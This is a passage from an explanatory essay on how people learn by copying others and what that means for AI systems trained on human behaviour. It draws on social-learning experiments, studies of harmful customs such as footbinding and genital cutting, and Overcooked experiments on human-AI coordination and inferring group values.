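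Rendell, Boyd and colleagues (2011), in *How copying affects the amount, evenness and persistence of cultural knowledge*, later used the same simulations to study how copying affects a culture. Populations that copied more knew more behaviours and remembered them for longer, but used fewer of them. They could fall back on the unused knowledge when the world changed. A machine trained only on what people currently do would miss that unused knowledge.

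A second tournament added a fourth move that let agents improve a behaviour they already knew. Miu, Rendell and colleagues (2024), in *The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution*, found that the best strategies made improvements only under certain conditions. Once a population had improved its behaviours a great deal, the simplest rule, which was to observe once and repeat that behaviour for life, could beat these strategies. By then, almost anything an agent saw was better than what it could discover alone. Manioc processing, if Henrich is right, is also a product of accumulated improvements, and so is much everyday technology. But blind copiers make no improvements themselves, so their strategy can succeed only after others have made them.

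### Whom people copy, and how much

Unlike agents in the first tournament, people can choose whom to observe. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* (Morishita and Suzuki, 2026) reviews evidence that people commonly follow the majority, copy those who have been successful, and copy those with prestige, meaning people whom many others have copied before.

Copying successful people works well when their success is visible. In *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests*, Miu, Gulley and colleagues (2018) analysed 47,967 entries to 19 contests in which anyone could see the code and scores of earlier entries and reuse the code. Most people made small changes to the leading entry. Among the entries that took the lead, small changes outnumbered radically new solutions by 16 to 1, although the new solutions brought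 much bigger gains when they worked. Scores improved enormously in every contest, while the code became less varied. The contests scored every entry automatically, whereas the insecure code that language models learned to imitate had no such scoring.

Prestige is a less direct signal than success, because a person may be famous for something irrelevant or because others copied them early. Following the majority has a similar weakness. If 70 people each tested a behaviour and kept it, their agreement is strong evidence, but if 69 of them copied the first, their agreement is hardly better evidence than one person's opinion.

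Schultner, Molleman and Lindström (2025), in *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, argue that people learn these rules from experience, though researchers have often treated them as fixed habits. In their model, a person estimates the value of an option by adding up its features, such as how big a rabbit is and how many others are hunting rabbits. Each feature has a weight that rises or falls with the rewards that follow. If the majority's choices keep bringing rewards, they gain weight, and the person follows majorities in new situations too.

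They tested this in six experiments with 1,941 people. In the first, participants chose repeatedly between two coloured squares while seeing what others had chosen. For one group, the majority usually chose the better square, and for the other group the minority did. Everyone then chose between two new squares. On the first choice, 92% of the first group followed the majority, compared with 30% of the second. A later experiment found that what people had learned carried over to a different task, in which they estimated the number of items on a screen. Those who had learned to trust others' choices moved their estimates further towards another person's.

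Reward learning can therefore produce several copying rules with one mechanism, although Morishita and Suzuki think the question needs more evidence. But a person can learn from rewards whom to trust only if the rewards arrive soon enough to connect them with the advice, as the manioc example shows.

When people can choose freely, they often copy too little. Experiments in Britain, the United States, Germany and Sweden had repeatedly found this. In *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West*, Mesoudi, Chang and colleagues (2015) tested whether it was true elsewhere. Their 292 participants designed virtual arrowheads and earned money according to how well the arrowheads worked. Before each hunt, they could change their own design or copy one of five earlier players, whose scores they could see.

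Copying usually went with higher earnings, but people didn't copy often. In the first season, British men copied on about 14% of hunts and men in mainland China on about 26%, according to the fitted model. Participants in Hong Kong and Chinese students who had recently moved to Britain copied about as often as British participants. Mesoudi and colleagues conclude that people learn how much to copy from their culture, so a population's reliance on copying can change within a generation or two.

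People copy manioc recipes faithfully but ignore a better arrowhead. One plausible reason is that the arrowhead task gives a score after every attempt, which makes experimenting feel worthwhile, while a cook gets no useful feedback on the poison. People's own abilities also affect how much copying helps. In *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning*, Taylor-Davies (2026) simulated foragers who had to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones and could notice only some of their features. Copying helped most at moderate levels of ability, because foragers who noticed almost nothing had little worth copying and those who noticed everything could learn well by themselves. As ability rose, following the majority became a better rule than copying the fittest.

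### Copying an action or inferring its goal

People also have to decide what to copy from the person they watch. Children are unusually faithful copiers. According to the BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?*, two-and-a-half-year-olds have similar mental abilities to chimpanzees but are far better at learning by copying. Children also copy steps that serve no purpose, which psychologists call over-imitation, and this is the right thing to do with manioc.

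Adults can switch between copying an action and inferring the goal behind it. In 2020, Caroline Charpentier, Kiyohito Iigaya and John O'Doherty separated these two strategies in an experiment with slot machines that paid tokens of different colours. Only one colour was valuable at a time. Participants watched someone who knew which colour was valuable, then chose for themselves.

Suppose another person has just played the left machine, which was the best source of green tokens, but the middle machine is now more likely to give them. An observer who copies the action plays the left machine, while one who has inferred that green is valuable plays the middle one. As Morishita and Suzuki summarise the result, people shifted from trial to trial towards whichever strategy was predicting more reliably. Copying the action is safer when the goal is hard to infer, but inferring the goal is better when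 the goal is clear and the situation has changed.

This resembles what Jacob and colleagues found in chess, where a program that combined human habits with a goal predicted people slightly better than one that used habits alone. It also suggests designing a machine to use both behavioural cloning and inverse reinforcement learning, relying more on whichever has recently predicted people better. For manioc, such a machine would still need some reason to keep a step whose purpose it couldn't infer.

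Whom people choose to watch depends on what they hope to learn. In an experiment that Morishita and Suzuki describe, most people preferred partners who chose consistently over partners who tried many options. Those who mainly copied actions had the strongest reason to want consistency, because many of the choices people make while trying out options are mistakes, and copying them gains little. Participants who preferred the more adventurous partners relied more on seeing what rewards the partners got.

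In these studies, what was good for the person being watched was also good for the watcher. Ana's tastes in the canteen, however, differed from the majority's. In 2024, Alexandra Witt and colleagues studied this situation by giving participants rewards that were related but not identical. An option that gave one person a high reward would probably give another a fairly high one, but not always, so someone who strictly copied others would often have ended up with another person's favourite.

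Participants used other people's results to decide where to look, which partly replaced their own exploration, and then relied on their own experience. The model that best fitted their behaviour treated another person's result as a noisier version of one's own. Maia4All similarly starts from other people's behaviour when modelling a new chess player, then corrects that starting point with a fairly small amount of evidence about the individual.

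### Learning from an AI that has learned from everyone

Many people now learn from AI systems that learned from people. Collins and colleagues added such a system to their simulation. At the end of each round, the AI updates to match the population average, so if 58% of agents have the right behaviour, the AI gives the right answer 58% of the time. In the next round, each agent can learn individually, copy another agent, or ask the AI without penalty.

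The population still settled at about 0.58. It stayed there when Collins and colleagues made copying other people harder or less reliable, which made the AI more attractive by comparison. As before, this is because when the AI gives better results than individual learning, more agents use it, fewer discover anything new, and the AI has less to learn from. An AI that gave the most common answer would often be more accurate than one that matched the average, but as long as some people still learned for themselves, the same process could reduce that advantage too.

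Collins and colleagues then tried several remedies.

| Remedy | Effect on the population's score |
|---|---|
| Use the AI only when its expected accuracy is higher than that of individual learning | None, though people use the AI much less |
| Check the AI's answer and learn individually if it is wrong | Higher, but by less when the world changes very quickly |
| Update the AI more often | Helps up to a point, then makes little difference |
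| Let the AI learn from the world directly | Much higher if the AI usually succeeds at low cost, lower if it often fails and people don't check |

Under the first remedy, a person knows that an AI is right 58% of the time but not which answers are wrong. Under the second, the person checks an answer, learns whether it is wrong, and gets a second chance to find the right behaviour. Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) report in *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* that helping agents choose among learning strategies does resolve a variant of the paradox, so the first remedy may not fail in every version of the problem.

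The last remedy makes the AI a source of discoveries, which removes the assumption that produced the paradox. A language model in its first stage of training fits that assumption fairly well. An agent that runs code and keeps what passes the tests learns partly from the world, but as the programming studies found, it learns only what the tests measure.

Collins and colleagues also considered what happens if relying on the AI makes people worse at learning for themselves. Each use of the AI cuts a person's chance of succeeding at individual learning by a tenth, so after seven uses the chance is less than half what it was. Even when people checked the AI's answers, the population did worse than it had when they checked answers without losing skill, because people who found a wrong answer were less able to replace it. The population recovered when people could also copy each other, which carried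 a larger penalty in the model than using the AI but didn't reduce their skill. Over time, the simulated agents used the AI less.

The simulation shows that easy access to what everyone already knows is not enough to improve that knowledge. It doesn't predict how much real AI systems will help, because its agents are much simpler than people and its AI has no abilities beyond the average of what they know. In the real world, wrong beliefs may also become harder to correct as they pass back and forth between people and models.

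### When copying a population is justified

The strongest reason to copy people is that they have kept what worked and dropped what didn't. This holds only if they notice the consequences and can act on them, or if groups with worse habits lose out over time. Copying other drivers is a good way to learn to steer, because a driver who steers badly finds out within seconds. This reason is much weaker for copying what drivers do at stop signs, because someone who rolls through usually gets away with it, and the rare crash may injure somebody else. Similarly, programmers who protect passwords badly may never hear of the break-in.

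The information also has to be recent enough. *Discountmachine* gave less weight to old observations when the world changed quickly. A language model trained on decades of public code needs a similar way to discount old examples, because without one it can suggest outdated methods, as Copilot did for passwords.

Copying only keeps paying if some source of new information remains. A single copier can leave the testing to others, but a system that most people use can't, because it changes how much testing everyone else does. The people being copied must also face roughly the same problem as the person who will live with the result. Henrich's cook and her neighbours all want to avoid being poisoned, so their common practice is a good guide for her, whereas the soda drinkers in the canteen are a poor guide to what Ana wants.

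The lesson of critical social learning is that a machine should check a copied practice when it can do so easily. Checking is hard when nobody can state the practice's purpose and its effects take years to appear. A designer then has to weigh the harm of keeping a useless step against the harm of dropping a vital one. For manioc, it is better to keep the tradition, since paralysis is far worse than a two-day wait. The choice is less clear when the custom itself does harm, because people can go on following it if each would suffer for being the first to stop.

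## Harmful customs: why a common practice may be one that nobody wants

Suppose every family in a town marks a wedding with a lavish feast. The feast leaves each family worse off by two months' income, even counting the pleasure it brings. A family that refuses to hold one loses business and marriage offers from the families that keep the custom. This loss equals five months' income multiplied by the share of other families that keep the custom.

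| Share of other families who follow | Cost of following | Cost of refusing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 5 | Follow |
| 60% | 2 | 3 | Follow |
| 40% | 2 | 2 | Either |
| 20% | 2 | 1 | Refuse |
| 0% | 2 | 0 | Refuse |

Every family loses 2 under the custom and would lose nothing without it. But when everyone follows the custom, a family that stops alone loses 5, so nobody stops. If the share of families following it falls below 40%, refusing brings a smaller loss than following, and each family that stops reduces that loss further for the others until the custom is gone.

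The main reason to copy people is that they drop what doesn't work, but here they don't. These families know exactly what the feast costs them, but none can risk being the first to drop it.

### What a learner sees

A machine that clones behaviour in this town learns to hold the feast. A machine that infers goals can make a worse mistake if it treats the feast as a private choice. With $\beta$ at 2, the noisy-choice formula from the canteen example predicts that only about three families in 1,000 refuse. From that refusal rate, the machine infers that the feast is worth about three months' income to a family, when its true value is minus two months' income.

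Fitting a separate model to each family doesn't help, because each family's own record also shows feasts. The machine has to include the neighbours' reaction in its model of why people act. Even then, it can't tell from this town's records alone whether a family loves feasts or fears how the neighbours would react. It would need records from towns where fewer people follow the custom, or it could ask each family in private whether they would rather live in a town without feasts, and here every family would say yes.

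Knowing this still doesn't free any family from the custom. An assistant that serves one family and understands it perfectly should advise holding the feast, because doing so saves the family three months' income. If every family had such an assistant, the custom would continue.

### Footbinding and the pledge

Footbinding in China and female genital cutting may have lasted for this reason, according to Mackie (1996) in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*. In footbinding, families bent a young girl's toes under her foot and bandaged it tightly for years. Female genital cutting means removing or injuring part of a girl's external genitals for non-medical reasons. Both cause severe pain and lasting injury, and perhaps one girl in ten died from footbinding.

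Mackie argues that both practices began as ways for powerful men to control the women they kept, then spread down the social scale as families competed to marry their daughters upwards. Once parents believed that no respectable man would marry a girl with natural feet, they bound their daughters' feet even if they opposed the practice. China's Manchu rulers tried to abolish footbinding in 1665 and failed despite harsh penalties.

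In 1874, missionaries founded a society whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise gave members' daughters possible husbands. Later societies used the same pledge, and campaigners told people that the rest of the world didn't bind feet. Mackie reports that in Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, the share of females with bound feet fell from 94% in 1899 to zero in 1919.

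In the town with the feasts, a pledge works if just over 60% of families join. If campaigners also convince people that a feast costs them 3 instead of 2, just over 40% is enough. In Mackie's model, a pledge can start with fewer people, because members can marry their children to each other and benefit before the rest of the population changes.

The anthropologist Hill Gates argued instead that footbinding declined when factory goods replaced the goods women made. Footbinding had been more common where women did work they could do with bound feet, such as making textiles at home, and women she surveyed almost never remembered hearing any campaign against it. Mackie replied that the two explanations are compatible. The speed of the change suggests that families depended on each other's choices, but we can't tell from the speed alone whether pledges or factories started it.

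Mackie predicted that pledges would also help to end genital cutting in Africa. In 1998, he learned that villagers in Senegal had invented the same technique without knowing about his article.

### Punishment can support almost any rule

In the feast example, the neighbours' disapproval is assumed. But people who shun a family also lose something, if only a customer, so it isn't obvious why anyone would do it.

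*Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) considers people who follow a rule, punish anyone who breaks it, and also punish anyone who fails to punish. If the punishment is severe enough, a group of such people is stable. Hardly anyone breaks the rule, so enforcing it takes little effort, while a person who breaks it alone suffers the full penalty. This reasoning applies whether or not the rule is any good, so a rule that everyone must carry a heavy stone can be as stable as a rule that everyone must share food.

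People are still tempted to obey the rule but leave the punishing to others. In Henrich and Boyd's (2001) model, a slight tendency to copy the majority can be enough to keep them punishing. When most people obey, punishers rarely have to act, so they would gain almost nothing by stopping. Copying others, which protects people from badly prepared manioc, can therefore also keep a useless or cruel rule in place.

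A machine that watches people enforce a custom should be careful about concluding that they support it, because some of them may be punishing others to avoid being punished themselves.

### Mistaken beliefs about what others think

The families in the feast example know how their neighbours will react. In real life people often guess, and a custom can survive because they guess wrong. When most people privately hold one view but think most others hold the opposite, psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance.

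Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, looked for this in Saudi Arabia, where husbands commonly have the final word on whether their wives work. They gathered 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in groups of about 30 from the same area. On average, each man knew 15 of the others in his group. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men then guessed how many others in their group had agreed, with a prize for the closest guess. About three-quarters guessed too low.

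The researchers showed a random half of the men the true figures for their group. All the men then chose between a $5 gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service.

| Outcome | Without the correction | With the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Husband chose the job service | 23% | 32% |
| Wife applied for a job outside the home within 3–5 months | 6% | 16% |
| Wife had an interview for such a job | 1% | 6% |

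The increase in sign-ups came entirely from men who had guessed too low. The later figures rely on what husbands said by phone, and about a quarter of the men were no longer in the study by then. Employment outside the home also seemed to rise, but the study was too small to tell whether this was chance.

In a separate experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a choice between a one-day job at home and a better-paid version outside. Telling them that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women's work outside the home raised the share who chose the outside job from 18% to 33%.

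Only 4% of the men in that national survey had wives who worked outside the home. A machine that learned from their behaviour would miss the support for women working almost completely. Learning from their conversations might not help much more, since many men said they rarely discussed the subject, and those men misjudged other people's views the most.

Agreeing that women should be *allowed* to work is weak support, though. Even after the correction, about two-thirds of the husbands took the gift card. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of students in Riyadh, found much the same underestimation but very different patterns when it asked how women's work affects the family. A machine that relied on a single survey question could easily mistake tolerance for enthusiasm.

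### Evidence from Sudan

Mackie's account makes a prediction that researchers can check. Suppose a successful marriage is worth $b$ to a family, cutting a daughter costs $c$, and marriages succeed only between families with the same practice. If a share $x$ of families cut, cutting is worth $bx - c$ on average and not cutting is worth $b(1-x)$. The two are equal when

$$x = \frac{b+c}{2b}.$$

With $b = 5$ and $c = 2$, this is 70%. Above that share everyone ends up cutting, and below it everyone stops. Communities should therefore have cutting rates close to either 0% or 100%.

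Efferson, Vogt and colleagues, in *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*, tested this in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira. Parents may not answer honestly when officials ask about cutting, so the researchers looked for traces of henna. Families there put henna on a girl's feet when they have her cut, and it stays on her toenails for weeks. Photographers took pictures of the feet of girls starting school, and doctors asked about cutting during the usual medical examination.

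Only one community had a rate of 100%. The others had rates spread across the range below that, with no gap between communities that cut and those that didn't. Families who cut and families who didn't often lived next door to each other.

A community might contain two groups that marry only among themselves, each with its own norm. To check for this, the researchers measured the unconscious attitudes of 2,260 adults with a test that pairs drawings of cut and uncut girls with positive and negative words. Two opposing norms should have produced two clusters of scores, but the scores formed only one.

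Efferson and colleagues don't conclude that marriage prospects are irrelevant, since some families in every community said they would refuse a match because of the other family's practice. But the results are strong evidence against the simple explanation that these communities were stuck with a custom everyone would abandon together. A study of 13 West African countries also pointed to differences between families, attributing 87% of the variation in the persistence of cutting to households and individuals (cited in La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026, *Changing Culture and Norms in Developing Countries*).

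### When social influence can reverse a custom

Differences between families also change what a campaign can achieve. In the feast example, if families' private costs are spread evenly from −3 to 7, the average is still 2, but 30% of families have a negative cost, meaning they like the feast enough to hold it without any pressure.

A family stops when its private cost is greater than the cost of refusing. If a share $q_t$ of families have stopped at time $t$, the share who stop next is

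$$q_{t+1} = \frac{7 - 5(1-q_t)}{10} = 0.2 + 0.5\,q_t.$$

Starting from full adherence, this gives 20%, then 30%, then 35%, and settles at 40%. The town ends up with a stable mixture, as in Sudan, and has no tipping point. A campaign's effect now depends on whom it persuades to stop for good.

| Families the campaign persuades | Share who eventually stop |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| The 20% most willing to stop | 40% |
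| A random 20% | 60% |
| The 20% most attached to the feast | 80% |

Persuading the families most attached to the custom works best because their example then moves undecided families. There is nothing to gain from persuading those most willing to give it up, since they had already stopped.

Efferson, Vogt and Fehr (2020), in *The promise and the peril of using social influence to reverse harmful traditions*, found this pattern in more general models. They also show that a tipping point may not exist even when every family would follow a large enough majority in either direction. A field experiment in 122 Sudanese communities confirmed that, in practice, the people most attached to a tradition are the hardest to persuade. They therefore recommend trying to persuade a random sample, especially where people mix mainly with others who share their views. Many programmes have instead worked with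 people already inclined to stop. Vogt warned in a University of Zurich announcement that public declarations may do little more than gather such families together.

Pressure from outside can even strengthen a custom. In 1956, a council of local leaders in Kenya's Meru district banned genital cutting. Many people saw the council as a tool of the colonial government, and thousands defied the ban over the next three years, including some girls who cut each other with razor blades. Efferson and colleagues found that when a group uses a custom to distinguish itself from outsiders, social influence usually does much less to end it.

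### When people want the harmful practice

A machine that ignored what a population does and learned what each person privately wants would work fairly well for the Saudi men, whose private opinions differed from what they thought others believed. It would work less well for genital cutting, because some parents sincerely want it. If the machine modeled such a parent perfectly, it would recommend cutting, and the daughter would suffer.

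Preferences can also adapt to bad circumstances. The philosopher Jon Elster described this in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster distinguished this from deliberately learning to want less, since the fox doesn't notice why its mind changed. One sign of an adapted preference is that it reverses when the option becomes available, so a model trained only on data from before then can't detect the reversal.

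The economist Amartya Sen argued that people in lasting hardship may learn to be content with very little, which makes their satisfaction a poor measure of how well they live. In a health survey he cited from 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, almost half of widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with 2.5% of widows, although widows in India were typically worse off. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who didn't protest about their lack of clean water until a government programme taught them to expect better. She concluded that justice needs a list of things every person should be able to do and be, whatever that person has learned to accept.

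Mackie describes a related problem, the "belief trap", in which testing a belief seems too dangerous. Some groups in Nigeria believed that a baby would die if its head touched the clitoris during birth, so no mother wanted to test this. Women may also have nothing to compare their condition with. Sudanese women told one interviewer that they urinated normally, then explained that this took about 15 minutes. Such a belief can look to a machine much like the Tukanoan rule about leaving manioc to stand, because in both cases everyone complies and nobody tests the belief.

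However, not every preference one dislikes is an adaptation. In Sierra Leone, cutting is part of a ceremony called Bondo, through which girls join a women's society, learn practical skills and form friendships. Women can have good reasons to value all of that. La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott describe two programmes there. One held discussions of the harms and benefits of cutting, and the other encouraged communities to keep Bondo but replace the cut with a different sign. Three years later, each had reduced the probability of a girl being cut by 7 to 8 percentage points, or about 23%. The second programme depended on understanding why people wanted the ceremony, which one can't learn from a record of who cuts their daughters.

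### A floor of objective standards

If both behaviour and preferences can mislead a machine, its designers might give it some standards that come from neither. In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) propose a "floor" that no user's or population's preferences can override. They argue that an AI system should aim for competence, measured by whether it solves the user's problem, but must stay factually accurate, honest and lawful. Above the floor, it can adapt to local manners and to real differences in values, such as how to weigh economic growth against conservation.

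Kazeev and Phan start from the same problem as the feasts, that a common practice may be one nobody wants. In surveys in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt, about nine in ten people said it was common to get a job through personal connections. They regard relying on connections as a sensible response to bad institutions, but an AI that helped everyone do it would make those institutions harder to change. They also cite estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, while only about 30% of adults believe that physical punishment is necessary. The figures measure different things, but they suggest that many parents hit children without believing it is necessary.

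Accurate information would help where a custom rests on a mistaken belief. An AI could tell Saudi men what other men think, or tell parents what cutting does to a girl's health. It wouldn't help in the original feast example, where everyone's beliefs are already correct. A competent assistant would still tell each family to hold the feast, unless it could help families organise a pledge.

One objection is that someone has to choose the floor, and that this one reflects a particular Western tradition. Kazeev and Phan accept that their choice comes from a tradition, but reply that each standard can be tested without relying on anyone's preferences: accuracy depends on the facts, competence on results, honesty on what the system itself represents as true, and lawfulness on whether rules apply predictably to everyone.

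This reply explains how to check whether a system meets the standards, but it doesn't show that the standards are right or sufficient. Physical punishment of children at home is legal in more than 130 countries and territories, and a law that permits it can be perfectly predictable. Requiring competence doesn't rule out such punishment either, because Kazeev and Phan let the user's goal determine which results count, and a parent's goal may be obedience. An AI could honestly explain the harm and still advise the parent on how to punish. To prevent that, someone has to decide that the floor should also include a commitment to protecting children.

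Kazeev and Phan suggest publishing each version of the floor with its reasons, so that the people it affects can challenge it. Given what happened in Meru, how much say those people have could matter as much as which standards the designers choose. Training on pooled preferences doesn't avoid that choice, because a company still decides whose preferences to collect.

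## A cooking game: learning the values of a group

*Overcooked* is a video game in which cooks share an awkward kitchen and race to serve meals. Researchers use a simplified version to study how well machines work with partners they have never met. More than 700 papers have done so, according to *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026). Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. In the usual version, both cooks earn the same points for every soup.

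A machine that plays this version already knows the goal and only has to predict how its partner will act. A later version gives each cook a separate score, so a cook who helps the other gives up points. Researchers have used it to test whether a machine can learn how much a group of people value helping.

### A population model as a practice partner

Learning by self-play, as AlphaZero did, works well in competitive games, because an opponent's mistakes can only help. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example in which a program plans for 3 points and gets 7 because its opponent makes a mistake. When the players share a score, mistakes hurt both of them. In the paper's cooperative example, a program that assumes a perfect partner plans for 8 points and gets 1.

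Carroll's team recorded pairs of people playing in five kitchens, kept about 15 games per kitchen, and randomly split the records into two halves. They used behavioural cloning on one half to model a human player, then used reinforcement learning to train an agent to score as highly as possible alongside this clone. A second clone, made from the other half, stood in for people during testing. For comparison, they also trained agents without human data, one with copies of itself and others in a population of three.

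The agents that had never practised with a human model scored far less with the stand-in than with agents like themselves. The agent that had practised with the clone did best. A clone that played the game itself usually scored in between.

The researchers then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one type of agent in all five kitchens. The agent that had practised with the clone scored higher than both rivals in three kitchens and about as well as the better rival in the other two. Across all five kitchens, its lead was statistically significant over both the self-trained agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained one (p < 0.01). In some kitchens, a person and this agent outscored two people playing together. However, the researchers had removed 41 games, largely because the people in them seemed more interested in testing the agent than in making soup. With those games included,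 the lead over the self-trained agent fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

One kitchen is a ring, where two cooks collide unless they walk in the same direction. The self-trained agents usually expected one particular direction and kept bumping into people until they gave way. The agent that had practised with the clone tended to follow the person's choice of direction when it carried onions.

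The agent uses the population model to predict what its partner will do, much as Diplodocus used its model of human Diplomacy players. It then does whatever earns the most points given those predictions, so it can cook better than the people whose play the model was built from. The predictions have to be reasonably good, though. The agent gained less from practising with the clone in the two kitchens where the clone was a poor model of people.

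### Practice without human data

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their result. Perhaps any clumsy, unpredictable partner would have prepared the agent for a wider range of situations, whether or not it resembled a human. They thought this unlikely, but later work gives it some support.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained 32 agents separately, each playing with copies of itself, and saved every agent when it was untrained, half-trained and fully trained. A new agent then practised with all 96 versions. In games with 114 people, it delivered more soups than an agent that had practised with a model trained to imitate people, and people preferred it as a partner. When the new agent practised only with fully trained partners, it and a human stand-in delivered 4.7 soups per game instead of 10.6. The comparison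 doesn't show that human data are useless, since the imitating model was trained on only half the data from five games between people in each kitchen.

Zhang and colleagues varied the kitchens as well as the partners during training. Their agent then played with 73 people in two kitchens it had never seen and outscored five rival agents, including one trained by Strouse's method in those same kitchens. It also learned to estimate a partner's skill during a game. In one situation with a less trained artificial partner, it tended to put its onion in the pot that needed only one more, so that at least one soup got started. With a skilled partner, it used the nearest pot and left the rest to the partner. Its estimates of human players' skill loosely matched the experience they reported. An agent can therefore adapt to an individual without earlier records of that person or anyone else.

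These methods work because the designers know what counts as success. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, where tomato soup takes many more moves to make than onion soup. Partners trained to maximise the score all make onion soup, so an agent that has practised only with them will spoil the plans of someone who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a known, fixed reward and doesn't infer what people prefer.

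### What two groups of cooks gave away

*Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the game to infer what people value. The researchers recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 of whom described themselves as White and 110 as Latino. Earlier research suggested that Latinos in the US tend to put more weight on the welfare of the group, so the researchers expected the Latino participants to help more.

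Each participant cooked on the left side of a divided kitchen, close to the onions. The cook on the right was a computer program, though participants didn't know this. It had to walk much further for each onion and called for help whenever it passed the gap between the two sides empty-handed. Participants could put an onion in the gap for it, but this left less time for their own soups. Each soup earned 10 points for the cook who delivered it, and a round lasted 60 seconds.

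In the first round, Latino participants gave away an average of 0.24 onions per soup they delivered, and White participants gave 0.14. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

The researchers then split the records into 2,958 short sequences, each starting when a participant picked up an onion and ending when they put it in their own pot or in the gap. Only 476 (16%) ended with a gift. The researchers used inverse reinforcement learning to fit one reward function to the Latino participants' sequences and another to the White participants'. For comparison, they fitted a third to the gifts alone and a fourth to the sequences that ended in the participant's own pot.

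The reward functions score each situation using 18 numbers that describe things like the cook's position and whether the other cook is holding an onion. Both groups' functions give a high value to onions in the cook's own pot. If that value is set to 1, the other cook having an onion is worth 0.27 in the Latino group's function and 0.08 in the White group's.

To summarise a whole reward function, Oliveira and colleagues defined a sharing ratio:

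$$\text{sharing ratio} = \frac{\bar r(\text{sharing})}{\bar r(\text{cooking})}, \qquad \bar r(\tau) = \frac{1}{n_\tau}\sum_{t=1}^{n_\tau} \tilde r_t$$

Here $\tau$ is a sequence of $n_\tau$ steps that ends with the cook either sharing an onion or cooking with it, and $\tilde r_t$ is the learned reward at step $t$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the average reward per step is 0.3 in a sharing sequence and 0.6 in a cooking sequence, the ratio is 0.5. The function fitted to gifts had the highest ratio, followed by the Latino function, the White function and the one fitted to selfish sequences.

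### What goals add to average behaviour

Oliveira and colleagues accept that a machine could reproduce each group's average behaviour by copying it. A reward function becomes useful when the kitchen changes, because it includes an estimate of how much a gift is worth compared with the cook's own soup.

Suppose that in a new kitchen it takes 10 seconds to put an onion in one's own pot and only 2 seconds to pass it to the other cook. If nothing else matters, using the onion oneself earns 0.1 points of learned reward per second. Passing it earns 0.135 per second with the value inferred from Latino participants and 0.04 with the value inferred from White participants. An agent with the Latino participants' value would now pass the onion, while one with the White participants' value would still keep it. As with the tea in the canteen, a clone has no records of this situation to copy.

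The researchers tested both reward functions in six new kitchens without further training. Passing an onion took fewer steps than cooking with it in three of them, more steps in two and about the same number in one. The Latino group's function had the higher sharing ratio in all six. The functions therefore still rank the two groups in the same order, but because no people played in these kitchens, the test doesn't show whether the functions predict what either group would do.

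The last test replaced onions with money. At each of 100 steps, an agent could keep its savings or give one unit to a poorer agent. Its income of about 1.25 units per step barely covered its expenses of 1.2, while the poorer agent had the same expenses and received only about 0.25. The agent with the Latino values donated more often than the one with the White values.

This result follows almost directly from how the researchers set up the task. They decided by hand that "the other cook has an onion" should become "the other agent has money", and carried over the values of 0.27 and 0.08. An agent that puts more value on the other agent having money will tend to give more. Oliveira and colleagues suggest that later research should have people play the donation game, because values learned in one setting may not apply in another. They cite a study in which Maasai men played a trust game differently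 when the experimenter described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

### How much the group says about a person

The two groups overlap a lot. Their averages were only 0.10 apart, while the standard deviation, which measures how much people differ from their group's average, was 0.28 for Latino participants and 0.21 for White participants. Group membership therefore accounts for about 4% of the variation between participants. If the amounts followed bell curves, a randomly chosen Latino participant would give more than a randomly chosen White participant about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups were identical. This is only a rough estimate, because nobody can give fewer than zero onions and the real distributions must be lopsided.

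The groups also differed in gender balance, with women making up 78% of the White group but only 52% of the Latino group. Men gave more than women, and in the study's appendix the effect of gender is twice the size of the difference between the cultural groups. The Latino participants still gave significantly more when the researchers took gender into account, but the data used to fit the reward functions were not balanced by gender. Some of what the machine learned as a cultural difference may therefore be a difference between men and women.

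Recent experience also affected how much participants gave. In the second round, they moved to the disadvantaged side, and half of them received onions from a program. When they returned to the left side in the third round, those who had received help gave roughly twice as much as they had in the first, while the others hardly changed. The difference between the cultural groups was statistically significant only in the first round. If a minute of receiving help can change behaviour this much, the first round is an unreliable measure of a lasting cultural value.

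The stakes were also low. Participants received a flat $2 however many soups they made, so generosity lost them only game points, and Oliveira and colleagues note that real money might change the difference between the groups. They present the study, which covered two groups and one form of altruism, as a proof of concept. The method also depends on the designers' choice of what a reward function can measure. If they had left out everything about the other cook and the gap, the machine could hardly have learned that anyone valued helping.

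A machine that applied a group's reward function to every member of the group would make the same mistake about a generous White cook that the canteen machine made about Ana. It would also need data on each person's ethnicity, or a way to guess it.

Group data is better used as a first guess that the machine quickly corrects, as Maia4All does for chess players. Suppose that half of the variation within each group reflects lasting differences between people and the other half is chance. If a cook gives away one onion per soup in the first round, a machine that started from the White average should estimate the cook's usual rate at 0.57, and one that started from the Latino average should estimate 0.62. After four such rounds, the estimates are 0.83 and 0.85, so the choice of starting group makes little difference.

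### Standards for a role

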